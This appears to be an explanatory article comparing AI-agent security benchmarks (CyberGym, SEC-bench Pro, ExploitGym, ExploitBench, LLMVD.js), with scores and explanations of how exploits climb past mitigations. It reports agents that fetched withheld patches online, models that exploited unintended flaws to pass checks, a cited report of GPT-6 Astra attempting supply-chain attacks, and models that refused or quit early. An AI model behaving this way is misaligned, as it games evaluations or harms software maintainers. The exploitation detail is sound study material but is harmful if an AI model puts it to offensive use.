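In the default task, the agent gets the description, the source code and the compiled driver. One task concerned GraphicsMagick, an image-processing program. The description named the vulnerable function and said that it didn't check whether one part of an MNG image file was long enough. GPT-4.1 searched the code for the function, worked out how the file format marks that part, and found a sample MNG file among the project's own tests. The first file it tried caused no crash. It then made that part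 one byte longer, and the sanitizer reported an error.

### The first scores

The first version of Wang and colleagues' CyberGym paper, from June 2025, reported a best score of 11.9%, which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet achieved with OpenHands, a general-purpose scaffold for coding agents. In the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.9% with the same scaffold and a limit of 100 steps per task. On a random sample of 300 tasks, GPT-5 scored 7.7% with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning, the best result in the paper.

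Some models did badly for reasons that had little to do with security. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 2.5%, partly because it often stopped to ask the user for confirmation. Three models trained specifically to fix ordinary software bugs scored 2% or less.

Different agents also solved different tasks. With GPT-4.1, four scaffolds each solved between 7.2% and 9.4% of the tasks, while 18.4% of the tasks were solved by at least one of them. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the scaffolds complement each other. Some of the gain may come from having four attempts, since running one scaffold four times would also have solved more tasks than running it once.

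GPT-4.1 failed on more than four fifths of the tasks even when it was shown where the program crashed and how the developers had fixed the flaw. It succeeded on 9.4% of tasks with the description, 13.1% with a stack trace added, and 17.1% with the patch and corrected code as well. Its main difficulty must therefore have been constructing an input that reached the flaw and met the conditions for triggering it.

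Agents also succeeded less often when the input saved by OSS-Fuzz was longer. For inputs under 10 bytes, Claude Sonnet 4 triggered 55.3% of the flaws and GPT-4.1 triggered 43.5%. For inputs of 10 to 99 bytes, their rates fell to 22.9% and 11.1%. About two thirds of the tasks have inputs of 100 bytes or more, and on these Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded roughly 10–15% of the time and GPT-4.1 at most 6.4%. Wang and colleagues explain that a longer input usually means the program does more complicated parsing before it reaches the flaw. Length is only a rough measure of difficulty, because a saved input may be longer than necessary.

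The agents also found new flaws by accident. Of the 759 inputs that crashed a patched build, 35 still crashed the latest version of the software. Wang and colleagues traced these to nine previously unknown flaws, which had existed for an average of at least 969 days. They also asked agents to look for new flaws in 431 projects and confirmed another 25.

### From 12% to 86%

AI companies now run CyberGym themselves and publish the results when they release a model. Most of the increase in scores came within a year. In *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem*, the security company depthfirst put the best earlier results at about 28% and reported about 53% for its own agent system. Soon afterwards, Anthropic reported 50% for its new model, Claude Opus 4.5.

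For Anthropic's later models, AI Era's *CyberGym Benchmark* lists the score of Claude Opus 4.6, and the website Tech Jacks Solutions gives the score of Claude Mythos Preview, citing the company's system card. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) gives the score of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work. Google claims in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* that its security model beats larger ones on CyberGym, and SiliconANGLE reports the model's score.

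| Model | Release | CyberGym score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 11.9% | Wang and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 17.9% | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | August 2025 | 22.0% (300 tasks) | Wang and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 50% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 66.6% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 83.1% | Anthropic |
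| GPT-5.5-Cyber | June 2026 | 85.6% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | September 2026 | 86.2% | Google |

Microsoft's MDASH, which combines several models and has specialised agents that debate their findings, scored higher still, at 88.45% in May 2026. AI Era credits the scaffold with the five-point lead over Mythos Preview, but the comparison can't separate the scaffold's effect from that of using several models.

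The rise from 12% to 86% is too large to come only from differences in method, but better models don't account for all of it. Wang and colleagues turned off extended reasoning in most of their runs to save money. OpenAI describes its settings only as "single-model evaluations", and Google's announcement of Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber doesn't describe the scaffold.

Google gave more detail about an earlier model. In *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*, Popa and Flynn (2026) explain that Google's security agent, CodeMender, could call the model up to five times before giving one final report. Google published the result as a "pass@1" score, which normally means one attempt per task. It took competing models' scores from their developers' reports, so the models in its chart didn't all run under the same conditions.

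### Does CyberGym still separate models?

The leading models' CyberGym scores are now too close to show much about which model is best. The top four in Google's September chart, as listed by Agentpedia, are Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber (86.2%), GPT-5.5-Cyber (85.6%), Claude Mythos 5 (83.8%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6%). If the first two ran on all 1,507 tasks, they differ by nine tasks.

Chance alone could produce a gap of that size. If the tasks are a random sample of similar flaws, a score of p on n tasks has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 85% on 1,507 tasks, this is about 0.9 percentage points, so each score is uncertain by nearly two points either way. Differences in scaffold could easily change a score by more than that.

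The test still distinguishes leading models from weaker ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, released in July, scored 77.5%. The best open-weight model on LLM Stats' June 2026 list, GLM-5.1, scored 68.7%.

The highest achievable score on CyberGym is probably below 100%. The filter for its descriptions had an error rate of about 4%, which would leave about 60 unsuitable tasks in the whole set. These tasks may therefore account for some of the top agents' remaining failures.

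Memorization is a more serious concern for the highest-scoring models in the table than it was for models in 2025. For four of the early models, Wang and colleagues compared success rates on flaws disclosed before and after the training data ended, and found no statistically significant difference. GPT-4.1 had the largest gap, with 9.7% on older flaws and 5.6% on newer ones, but the second figure is based on only eight successes. All of CyberGym's flaws were public by April 2025, so the latest models may have been trained on most of the patches, and the same comparison can no longer be made for them.

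Google also uses the archive behind CyberGym to prepare its models. Popa and Flynn say that more than ten years of OSS-Fuzz results help the company pick out high-quality vulnerabilities and so teach its models how security professionals work. They don't say whether Google left out CyberGym's flaws. However, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber also clearly beat the ordinary Gemini 3.5 Flash in their test on Chrome flaws that were not yet public, so memorised flaws can't account for all of the specialised model's advantage.

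OpenAI seems to be moving on from CyberGym to harder tests. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), which introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber in August, discusses ExploitGym, ExploitBench and several internal tests but not CyberGym.

### SEC-bench: flaws from bug reports

OSS-Fuzz covers only flaws that a fuzzer reached through a driver. Lee and colleagues wanted SEC-bench to include flaws reported in public bug trackers, where reports follow no common format and often lack a working input. Preparing these flaws by hand is slow, so the researchers used agents. One agent compiled the software, a second found or wrote an input that triggered the flaw, and a third isolated the patch. A manager agent checked their work and sent it back when necessary.

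The researchers narrowed 38,201 CVE entries to 898 that had enough documentation and a sanitizer report. The agents completed 200 of these, at an average cost of $0.87 each. The second agent, which tries to trigger the flaw, succeeded least often, at 39.4%, compared with 81.7% for compiling and 69.2% for patching. Two of the researchers then inspected all 200 cases and removed patches from the bug reports so that the agents being tested couldn't copy them.

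The best agent in the 2025 paper triggered 18.0% of the flaws and correctly patched 34.0%. The trigger rate is low given that the agents also received the sanitizer's error message. It is close to the 13.1% that GPT-4.1 achieved on CyberGym with a stack trace, though the models and projects differ.

The 200 flaws are also probably easier than average, because agents had already reproduced every one of them using the full bug report. They are not very varied either, since 132 of them come from five projects, including 43 from the multimedia software GPAC.

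### Longer tasks in browser engines and the kernel

*SEC-bench Pro*, which first appeared in May 2026, removes the driver and the description. It gives the agent the part of the source code to examine, the type of flaw and the kind of error to expect. The agent has to find the flaw and write a program that triggers it, without using a fuzzer. It writes JavaScript for V8 and SpiderMonkey. For the Linux kernel, it writes a C program that makes system calls, the requests through which ordinary programs use the kernel.

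Agents again helped build the tasks by reconstructing the flawed software from each report. The test included a flaw only if the known input triggered it in the old version but not in the patched one. Each agent under test had 90 minutes per task.

| Model and scaffold | V8 (103) | SpiderMonkey (104) | Linux kernel (137) | All (344) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 49 | 46 | 106 | 201 (58%) |
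| GPT-5.4, Codex | 36 | 26 | 72 | 134 (39%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 23 | 29 | 54 | 106 (31%) |
| GLM-5, OpenCode | 2 | 6 | 5 | 13 (4%) |

The three leading models all did better on the kernel than on either browser engine. According to *SEC-bench Pro*, this is because a program can reach a kernel flaw directly through system calls, whereas JavaScript can reach an engine flaw only by getting the engine to optimise code or arrange objects in a particular way.

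Time limits mattered much more than is apparent from the overall scores. Claude Opus 4.6 ran out of time on 208 of the 344 tasks. It solved about 73% of the tasks it finished, while GPT-5.5 solved about 60% of those it finished. Opus might not lead if given more time, because the tasks it finished were probably the easier ones. The researchers used Opus 4.6, which was no longer Anthropic's best model by then, because safeguards blocked newer Claude models from doing the work.

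Spending more did not produce better results. Opus cost $71.58 per solved task, compared with $19.23 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's failed attempts used more than twice as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as its successful ones. The open-weight models mostly stopped early and seldom caused any crash.

The kernel scores for the two OpenAI models come from offline runs. In earlier runs with internet access, the agents had downloaded some of the patches and triggering inputs that the test was supposed to withhold.

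*SEC-bench Pro* also suggests that CyberGym's check may reject some valid solutions. It found that a simpler rule, which required an input to crash the old build and leave the patched one running cleanly, would have rejected 204 of 464 valid solutions. CyberGym's rule probably rejects a smaller share, because it allows the patched build to fail as long as the sanitizer reports nothing.

Scores have risen quickly here too. In June 2026, OpenAI reported 63.1% for GPT-5.5 and 69.8% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. By September, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, it had reported 79.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.4% for GPT-6 Astra. Noze also says OpenAI measured its highest cyber scores without the released product's safeguards. OpenAI's score for GPT-5.5 is almost five points higher than the researchers' own, so part of the later rise may also come from how the company runs the test.

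### What a triggered flaw is worth

An agent that scores 86% on CyberGym is very good at finding inputs that trigger flaws described to it. But the driver passes each input straight to the library, and the programs people run may never do that. CyberGym doesn't test the inputs on any such program, so its scores can't show how many of the triggered flaws an outsider could reach.

The driver also makes the agent's job easier, because somebody has already chosen the entry point and written the setup code. *SEC-bench Pro* argues that agents can pass such tests by altering bytes instead of understanding the code. That may be true of some successes, especially with very short inputs, but GPT-4.1 read the relevant code in the GraphicsMagick task.

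The errors vary in how useful they are to an attacker. Three kinds make up about 60% of the tasks in CyberGym: reading past the end of a block of memory, using a value the program never set, and reading from an invalid address. These involve reading the wrong data rather than overwriting memory. Many only stop the program, but some can be serious. Heartbleed, which exposed servers' secrets, was a flaw of the first kind.

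SEC-bench Pro comes closer to a real attack, because web pages run JavaScript and ordinary programs make system calls. But its JavaScript engines run outside a browser, and in some tasks an agent can succeed by causing the failure of an internal check that exists only in debug builds.

In the kernel tasks, whether a solution works can depend heavily on the attacker's assumed privileges. Ordinary users can reach 98 of the 137 kernel flaws, while the rest require administrator rights. When the researchers ran every attempt as an administrator, GPT-5.5 triggered 73 of those 98 flaws, but 49 of the solutions failed from an ordinary account. In the final version of the test, which required an ordinary account for these flaws, the model triggered 78 of them. Most of those 78 solutions relied on user namespaces, a Linux feature that gives a process administrator-like powers inside its own compartment.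 Some systems restrict this feature.

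## Can agents turn a crash into control of a program?

CyberGym and SEC-bench stop once an input triggers a flaw. Two benchmarks from May 2026, ExploitGym (Wang and colleagues) and ExploitBench (Lee and Brumley), test whether an agent can go on to take control of the program. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, scored highest on both. Publicly available models seldom took control when the usual defences were on.

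### From a crash to control

A random name that is too long probably just crashes the C version of pantry-notes, but an attacker who knows what data follows the name in memory can choose a name that changes what the program does. If that data includes the length of a note, for example, the attacker could overwrite it with a larger number, and the program would then show them some of the memory beyond the note's end.

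This is a limited primitive because it reaches only part of the program's memory. The attacker may be able to extend it into a general primitive, which can read or write at any address the program uses. Some of those addresses hold the data that determines which instruction the processor runs next, so the attacker can change that data to redirect the program and eventually make it run new code.

The abilities that ExploitBench checks follow this climb, from the lowest tier to the highest.

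| Tier | Abilities | What the agent has shown |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 2 | Its input runs the patched function and the patched lines |
| Triggering | 3 | Its input makes the vulnerable build behave differently from the fixed one, produce a sanitizer report, or crash |
| Engine primitives | 4 | It can find an object's address, pass off chosen memory as an object, and read and write memory inside V8's sandbox |
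| General primitives | 5 | It can read and write anywhere in the program's memory, and locate three of its main regions |
| Control | 2 | It can send the program to a chosen address and run its own code |

Agents don't always reach these stages in this order. In one run that Lee and Brumley describe, Mythos Preview exploited a V8 flaw, CVE-2024-2887, in 94 turns, each made up of one round of thinking and one tool call. It caused a crash only after it had built all four engine primitives. A crash stops the program, so a good exploit avoids one until the attacker has control.

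An agent that reaches the top level of ExploitBench still hasn't taken over the computer. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compares that level to controlling an entire browser tab. Chrome puts a second sandbox around the process that runs a page, and ExploitBench doesn't test whether an agent can escape that sandbox.

### What the mitigations do

Mitigations leave the flaw in place but make some step between a crash and control of the program harder. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) puts a program's memory regions at new, random addresses each time the program starts, so an attacker can't reuse addresses learned on their own machine. The program's own code moves only if its developers compiled it to run from any address. The Linux kernel's equivalent, KASLR, picks a new address for the kernel each time the machine starts. Because of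 this randomisation, ExploitBench counts locating a memory region as a separate ability.

A stack canary is a secret value that protects the stack, the memory in which a program keeps track of the functions it is running. Each function's part of the stack includes a return address, where the program continues when the function ends. The canary is stored near this address, so an input that overflows towards the address normally changes the canary too. The program checks the canary before using the address and stops if the canary has changed.

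The V8 heap sandbox limits the memory an attacker can reach through a corrupted JavaScript object. Without it, the object can contain the address of any memory in the program, so an attacker who controls the object can reach that memory. With the sandbox on, V8 replaces these addresses with entry numbers in a table, and a corrupted object can give access only to what the table lists. The sandbox has been on by default since 2024. ExploitBench uses it as the boundary between engine primitives and general ones.

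Wang and colleagues also count restrictions on user namespaces as a kernel mitigation. Unlike the others, these restrictions reduce the amount of kernel code that an ordinary process can reach.

### How often agents succeeded without mitigations

ExploitGym contains 520 flaws in userspace programs (ordinary programs that run outside the kernel) from 161 open-source projects, plus 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues turned off these mitigations and gave each agent one attempt at each flaw, with a two-hour limit. Each model ran in a coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex, without the filters that normally block this kind of request.

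| Model | Userspace (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | All (898) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 (17.5%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 (13.4%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 (6.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 (1.7%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 (1.3%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 (0.8%) |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 (0.4%) |

Successful attempts by the two leading models took 50 to 55 minutes on average. Both solved 91 of the same tasks, while Mythos Preview alone solved 56 and GPT-5.5 alone solved 26. By these figures, at least one of the seven models solved 190 tasks, or 21%.

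Some models scored low as much because they gave up early or refused tasks as because they lacked skill. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 solved half as many tasks as Opus 4.6. Like Gemini 3.1 Pro, it often concluded early that a flaw was impossible to exploit and stopped. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds and GLM-5.1 refused 23, even without the filters.

Wang and colleagues may also not have given the two leading models the same instructions. Their paper says that Mythos Preview received an extra file of instructions, but Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic and ran that part of the experiment, say that all models had identical prompts. If the paper is right, the extra file may account for some of Mythos Preview's lead.

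GPT-5.4 turned a crash into control of the program in the task based on a flaw in V8's compiler, where the supplied input crashes only the debug build. It worked out that the flaw depended on the kind of object it passed to the engine. By passing a different kind, it got the release build to read past the end of an object. It extended this small overread until it could read any address, and from there redirected the program to start the helper that reads the secret. Google's fuzzers reported the flaw after GPT-5.4's training data ended, so the model is unlikely to have seen an exploit for it.

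### Why is the kernel hardest?

With the heap sandbox off, V8 was no harder for the models to exploit than userspace programs. Mythos Preview solved 20.5% of the V8 flaws and 20.6% of the userspace flaws, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 both did slightly better on V8. Wang and colleagues describe V8 as substantially harder, and their counts seem to support this, but the V8 set is only about a third as large as the userspace set.

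These rates also depend on how many of the flaws are exploitable at all. Agents exploited V8 flaws reported by people more often than those found by fuzzers. Wang and colleagues suggest that people tend to report flaws with a clear security impact, while many crashes found by fuzzers can't be exploited.

The kernel was harder for nearly every model. Mythos Preview's rate fell to 6.2%, and GPT-5.4 solved one task of 193. The exception was GPT-5.5, whose 11.4% was not far below its rates on the other two kinds of software. On *SEC-bench Pro*, kernel flaws were easier to trigger than the others, so the hard part is probably turning the resulting memory error into control.

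Wang and colleagues give several reasons for this. All running processes share the kernel's heap, so the memory layout the attacker is trying to predict keeps changing. Many kernel flaws are race conditions, which occur only if two operations overlap in a particular way, and the attacker can't fully control the timing. Kernels with different versions or settings may behave so differently that each needs its own exploit. Debugging a kernel requires a special setup, and a crash leaves the agent with little information about what went wrong.

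Impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation, because people had already exploited some of the kernel flaws. Those flaws come from kernelCTF, a Google programme in which people submit working exploits.

### What happened with mitigations on

Wang and colleagues then turned the mitigations on and had each agent repeat the tasks it had solved.

| Model | Userspace | V8 | Linux kernel | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
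| Claude Mythos Preview | 25 of 107 | 17 of 38 | 3 of 12 | 45 of 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 of 71 | 3 of 27 | 8 of 22 | 21 of 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 38 | 0 of 15 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 54 |
| The other four models | 0 of 30 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 38 |

The mitigations stopped most of the attacks, including GPT-5.4's attack on the V8 compiler. They also widened Mythos Preview's overall lead over GPT-5.5, from about 30% more successes to more than twice as many. The difference was greatest in V8, where Mythos Preview kept nearly half of its successes and GPT-5.5 kept a ninth. GPT-5.5 remained ahead on the kernel.

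The table probably exaggerates the effect of the mitigations, because an agent that solves a task once may fail the next time even if nothing has changed. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two of three runs on the flaws it could exploit. At that rate, it would have repeated only about 105 of its 157 successes even with the mitigations still off, so chance could explain up to roughly half of the drop from 157 to 45. Repeating the tasks without mitigations as well would have separated the effect of chance from that of the mitigations.

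The results also can't serve as success rates for all 898 flaws, such as 5% (45 of 898), because Mythos Preview didn't try the other 741 tasks with mitigations on. It might have solved a few of them on a second attempt.

Some of the kernel attacks may have failed because the researchers had made them impossible by restricting user namespaces. The restriction kept ordinary processes from reaching certain parts of the kernel, so even a highly skilled agent could not have exploited a flaw there.

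### Agents that used another flaw

These tables exclude working attacks that used a flaw other than the intended one. Counting every captured secret would narrow Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 from 31% (157 to 120) to 8% (226 to 210).

Wang and colleagues read through these runs. Most often, the agent found a more powerful flaw in nearby code while studying the intended one, and switched to it. Less often, it concluded that the intended flaw was useless and searched the program for others, sometimes by reading source code and in a few cases by fuzzing.

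The share of attacks that used the intended flaw ranged from 4 of 11 for GLM-5.1 to 54 of 65 for GPT-5.4. Even a capable model can have a low share. If the intended flaw is useless to an attacker, an agent can capture the secret only through another flaw, and more capable agents will find such flaws more often.

The higher counts may overstate the threat to up-to-date programs. An attacker will use any flaw that works, but the programs in ExploitGym are old versions, and an up-to-date program would give an attacker fewer flaws to choose from.

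### How far agents got against V8's normal defences

ExploitBench supplies the patch for each of its 41 V8 flaws but leaves on the heap sandbox, ASLR and the engine's other usual mitigations. Google's v8CTF programme pays $10,000 for the first working exploit of such a flaw, which suggests how difficult the work is for people. Lee and Brumley ran each model three times per flaw, for up to 300 turns, and credited it with every ability it showed in any of the three runs.

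| Model | Triggering | Engine primitives | General primitives | Chosen address | Own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
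| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each number is a count of flaws out of 41, and the last two columns show results for the two abilities in the control tier. Every model reached the patched code for at least 38 flaws, but this means little because the patch shows where that code is.

The four weakest models could sometimes trigger a flaw but rarely got further. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 built engine primitives for 10 to 16 flaws but almost never got past the heap sandbox. GPT-5.5 got past it on two flaws. On one of them, CVE-2024-2887, it showed every ability except running its own code, and it did that too when Lee and Brumley tested it in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. No other publicly available model ran its own code on any flaw.

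Mythos Preview exploited 18 of the 41 flaws (44%) to run its own code. GPT-5.5 fell far short of that, although Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports that sceptics had pointed to a range of other security benchmarks on which the two models matched.

The sandbox was still the largest obstacle for Mythos Preview. The model built engine primitives for 35 flaws but got past the sandbox on only 21, so the sandbox stopped it on 14, or 40%. It then failed to gain control on only three of the 21. Lee and Brumley write that the model met no boundary on the ladder and practically always went from engine primitives to general ones, but they calculate this only from the 21 flaws on which it got past the sandbox.

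On the flaws it fully exploited, Mythos Preview generally obtained its first engine primitives within about 40 turns, could read and write inside the sandbox by turn 60, and ran its own code between turns 110 and 200. These turn counts rise much more slowly than Lee and Brumley describe, with each step taking about ten times as many turns as the one before.

Other accounts of the same test give different figures. Cheng and colleagues report code execution on 21 flaws because they include runs in which the test's software sent the model reminders. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* quotes Brumley as saying that Mythos Preview can exploit such a Chrome flaw "about 50% of the time". That is true only if the model gets several attempts. It reached general primitives in 41 of its 123 ordinary runs, so its chance of full success in a single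 run was probably below one in three.

The two groups also disagree about who ran the tests. Lee and Brumley say Anthropic had no involvement in the measurements. Cheng and colleagues say Anthropic ran all the Claude models and passed the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. This disagreement is less worrying than it would be if the scoring relied on human judgement, because ExploitBench checks results automatically.

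### Which flaws were easier?

V8 runs both JavaScript and WebAssembly, a compact code format for web pages. A type-confusion flaw makes the engine treat one kind of data as another. Several of the public models built primitives from such flaws in the WebAssembly part of V8, but none built any from flaws in its JavaScript compiler.

Lee and Brumley attribute the difference to how much an agent has to keep track of. WebAssembly has few data types, the relevant code is in one place, and it takes only a few steps to get from the confusion to a primitive. A compiler flaw may depend on the order in which V8 applies many optimisations, and on whether it compiles a function before or after some other event. Compiler flaws also rarely cause a crash, so the agent gets less feedback.

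Lee and Brumley think that the type of flaw made little difference to Mythos Preview's performance. Its 18 full exploits include six for WebAssembly type confusion and three for flaws in the compiler and related parts. The other nine are labeled only as a "historical cohort", which doesn't specify their flaw types. The model could therefore exploit both types, but showing that they were equally easy for it would require a breakdown of those nine and of the flaws it failed to exploit.

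### Was Mythos Preview remembering exploits?

All 41 flaws were public before the test, and so were exploits for some of them. ExploitBench's challenges change, but a model could still reuse a general plan of attack it had memorised. Lee and Brumley don't claim to have ruled out memorisation. They say that agents drew on techniques from their training data, much as a human specialist would.

Two cases suggest that Mythos Preview could do more than reproduce what it had memorized. The first is CVE-2023-6702, for which the known exploits worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Lee, who has reported over 20 browser flaws, told Cheng and colleagues that he had privately discussed the technique it used with the person who wrote an earlier exploit. They had dismissed the technique as too complex, and he knew of no public information about it.

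The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* describes a second case, in which Mythos Preview reproduced CVE-2024-0519. Lee says human researchers had failed to reproduce this flaw for more than a year. After reading the model's transcripts, he compared the model to a "fairly competent" browser security researcher. Both cases depend on Lee's knowledge of what was public, though few people are better placed to judge.

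### Why the two tests give such different rates

Mythos Preview exploited 17 of ExploitGym's 185 V8 flaws (9%) with mitigations on, compared with 18 of 41 (44%) on ExploitBench. Both tests used V8 with the heap sandbox on, so most of the difference must come from the tests' choice of flaws and their rules.

ExploitBench takes its flaws from a public tracker of V8 exploits, according to Cheng and colleagues, so most had probably attracted attention because they looked useful. ExploitGym includes many fuzzer-discovered crashes that may be useless to an attacker. Agents also had three attempts on ExploitBench, while on ExploitGym they had to succeed once without mitigations and again with them. ExploitGym then rejected attacks that used the wrong flaw.

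The 9% figure is a better estimate of how many reported V8 flaws an agent could turn into attacks, though nobody knows how many of the 185 are exploitable. For what the agent can do with a promising flaw, the 44% figure is a better guide.

ExploitBench also shows differences that ExploitGym does not. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only two of ExploitGym's V8 tasks without mitigations, but on ExploitBench it built engine primitives for 16 of the 41 flaws, more than any other public model. An attacker with some skill could start from those primitives. However, ExploitGym covers far more software, and ExploitBench can't show how a model would do against the kernel or an image library.

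### Scores since May 2026

Newer models have done much better on both tests. OpenAI published scores for its own models and Anthropic's in its September announcement of GPT-6 Astra. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity* gives Claude Mythos 5's ExploitBench score, taken from an earlier OpenAI table.

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% |
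| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 78% | 28.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with fewer safeguards | not given | 30.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% |

The ExploitGym column shows the share of tasks solved, while the ExploitBench column shows the average share of 16 abilities that the agent demonstrates, according to Epoch AI. A model can therefore score well on ExploitBench without fully exploiting many flaws. For example, Penligent lists a score of 74.2% for Mythos Preview, which ran its own code on only about half of the flaws.

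Even these percentages aren't all comparable. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 out of 16 abilities on the public leaderboard, which is 62%, while OpenAI's figure is 74.2%. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes OpenAI's score for Astra as combining the abilities shown across five attempts per flaw, while the leaderboard averages over attempts. If OpenAI scored Mythos Preview the same way as Astra, that could explain its higher figure.

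Astra solved 42.4% of ExploitGym, or about 381 tasks, well over twice Mythos Preview's 157. Some of that increase comes from extra time, because OpenAI ran its models without a time limit, while the May figure came from runs limited to two hours. But the improvement is real, because Astra alone solved far more tasks than the 239 that all the models in Wang and colleagues' study solved between them, even with some longer runs included.

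Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench means it was credited with every ability on every flaw, but it may not have used the intended flaw each time. According to Socket, Astra failed on one task, recalled a different known flaw in the same version of V8, and used that one to run its code. ExploitBench's checks still accepted the attack.

OpenAI itself doubted the 100% result because the model might have seen the flaws in training, so it built a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws from June to August 2026. Agents had to run their own code in V8 and in official Chrome releases for Linux, with no credit for partial progress. Astra succeeded 39.0% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.5% of the time, or 11.5% with looser limits.

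The fall from 100% to 39.0% is too large for memory alone to explain. The new set involves complete browsers and recent versions of Chrome, and OpenAI warns that some of the flaws in the set may not allow code execution at all. Sol's fall from 78.5% also reflects the loss of partial credit. Its low score fits Irregular's outside assessment, *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which found clear limitations against hardened targets.

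These scores are for models without their usual safeguards. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked 88.2% of attempts before the agent's first action, and none of the rest got past looking around. The version of Astra that OpenAI released in September refuses to write exploits.

Astra's 39.0% is still the best evidence that an agent can take control of current, well-defended software through known flaws, because the flaws in the test are too recent for Astra to have learned from many published exploits. In the same test, Astra also found two unreported flaws in the software and used them in its attack.

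## Can agents find unknown flaws in libraries and exploit them?

GPT-6 Astra found two unreported flaws and used them in an attack. Most claims that an AI system has discovered a flaw don't involve a working exploit. The agent may only have found suspicious code, or it may also have confirmed the flaw with an input that triggers it.

If an agent reads the pantry-notes code and notices that readNote never checks the final path, it has found a candidate flaw. It confirms the flaw by making readNote return a file from outside the notes folder. The project's maintainers also have to agree that the behaviour is a flaw, and sometimes they don't.

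It is hard to test agents on unknown flaws. The tester has to know about a flaw to score the agent, but if the flaw is public, the model may have read about it in training. Zhu and colleagues tested agents on web flaws that were newer than their model and withheld the descriptions. Researchers working on other software have also disguised the code, used unpublished flaws, searched brand-new packages and planted flaws of their own.

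### Searching npm packages without a report

*Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* introduces LLMVD.js, a system that gets a package's source code but no vulnerability report. It divides the work among four agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The first lists any code that might contain path traversal, command injection, code injection or prototype pollution, and deliberately lists too much. The second discards candidates that outside input can't reach. The third works out what an exploit would need, such as which function to call and what form the input should take. The fourth writes exploits, runs them and revises them. An exploit counts as successful if it triggers a marker event.

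The researchers first ran the system on 517 packages with known flaws, from SecBench.js and a similar collection called VulcaN. They inspected every exploit that passed the automatic check and accepted exploits for 433 packages (84%). FAST, the best conventional tool that searched whole packages, exploited 111. Explode.js exploited 223, but only when the researchers told it which file to examine.

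On 299 packages, with the same model and up to three attempts each, LLMVD.js produced valid exploits for 268 and PoCGen for 253, even though only PoCGen had the vulnerability reports. LLMVD.js was also slightly cheaper, at 8.5 cents per package against 9.7. Having to find the flaw was therefore not a major obstacle here, whereas Fang and colleagues' agent almost always failed without the descriptions.

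One reason is that the packages are small. Ninety percent of the packages in the two collections contain fewer than about 32,500 tokens of JavaScript, which a model can read in one go. The agents also never had to recognise a safe package, because every package in the test had a flaw of one of the four types.

About a quarter of the system's findings were in files that the collections don't list as vulnerable. Some of these may be real flaws that nobody had labelled, and others are presumably false alarms.

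### Could the model have remembered the flaws?

Both collections were public before GPT-5-mini's training cutoff. To test for memorization, the researchers disguised 143 of the packages by renaming variables, stripping comments and changing package names. The system exploited 108 of them before the disguise and 107 after.

The one library it lost was lodash, a large collection of general-purpose functions. In the original code, the agents reported eight possible flaws. In the disguised version, the first agent searched aimlessly through about 1,046 files until it ran out of steps, and reported nothing. It had apparently relied on names and comments to navigate the code.

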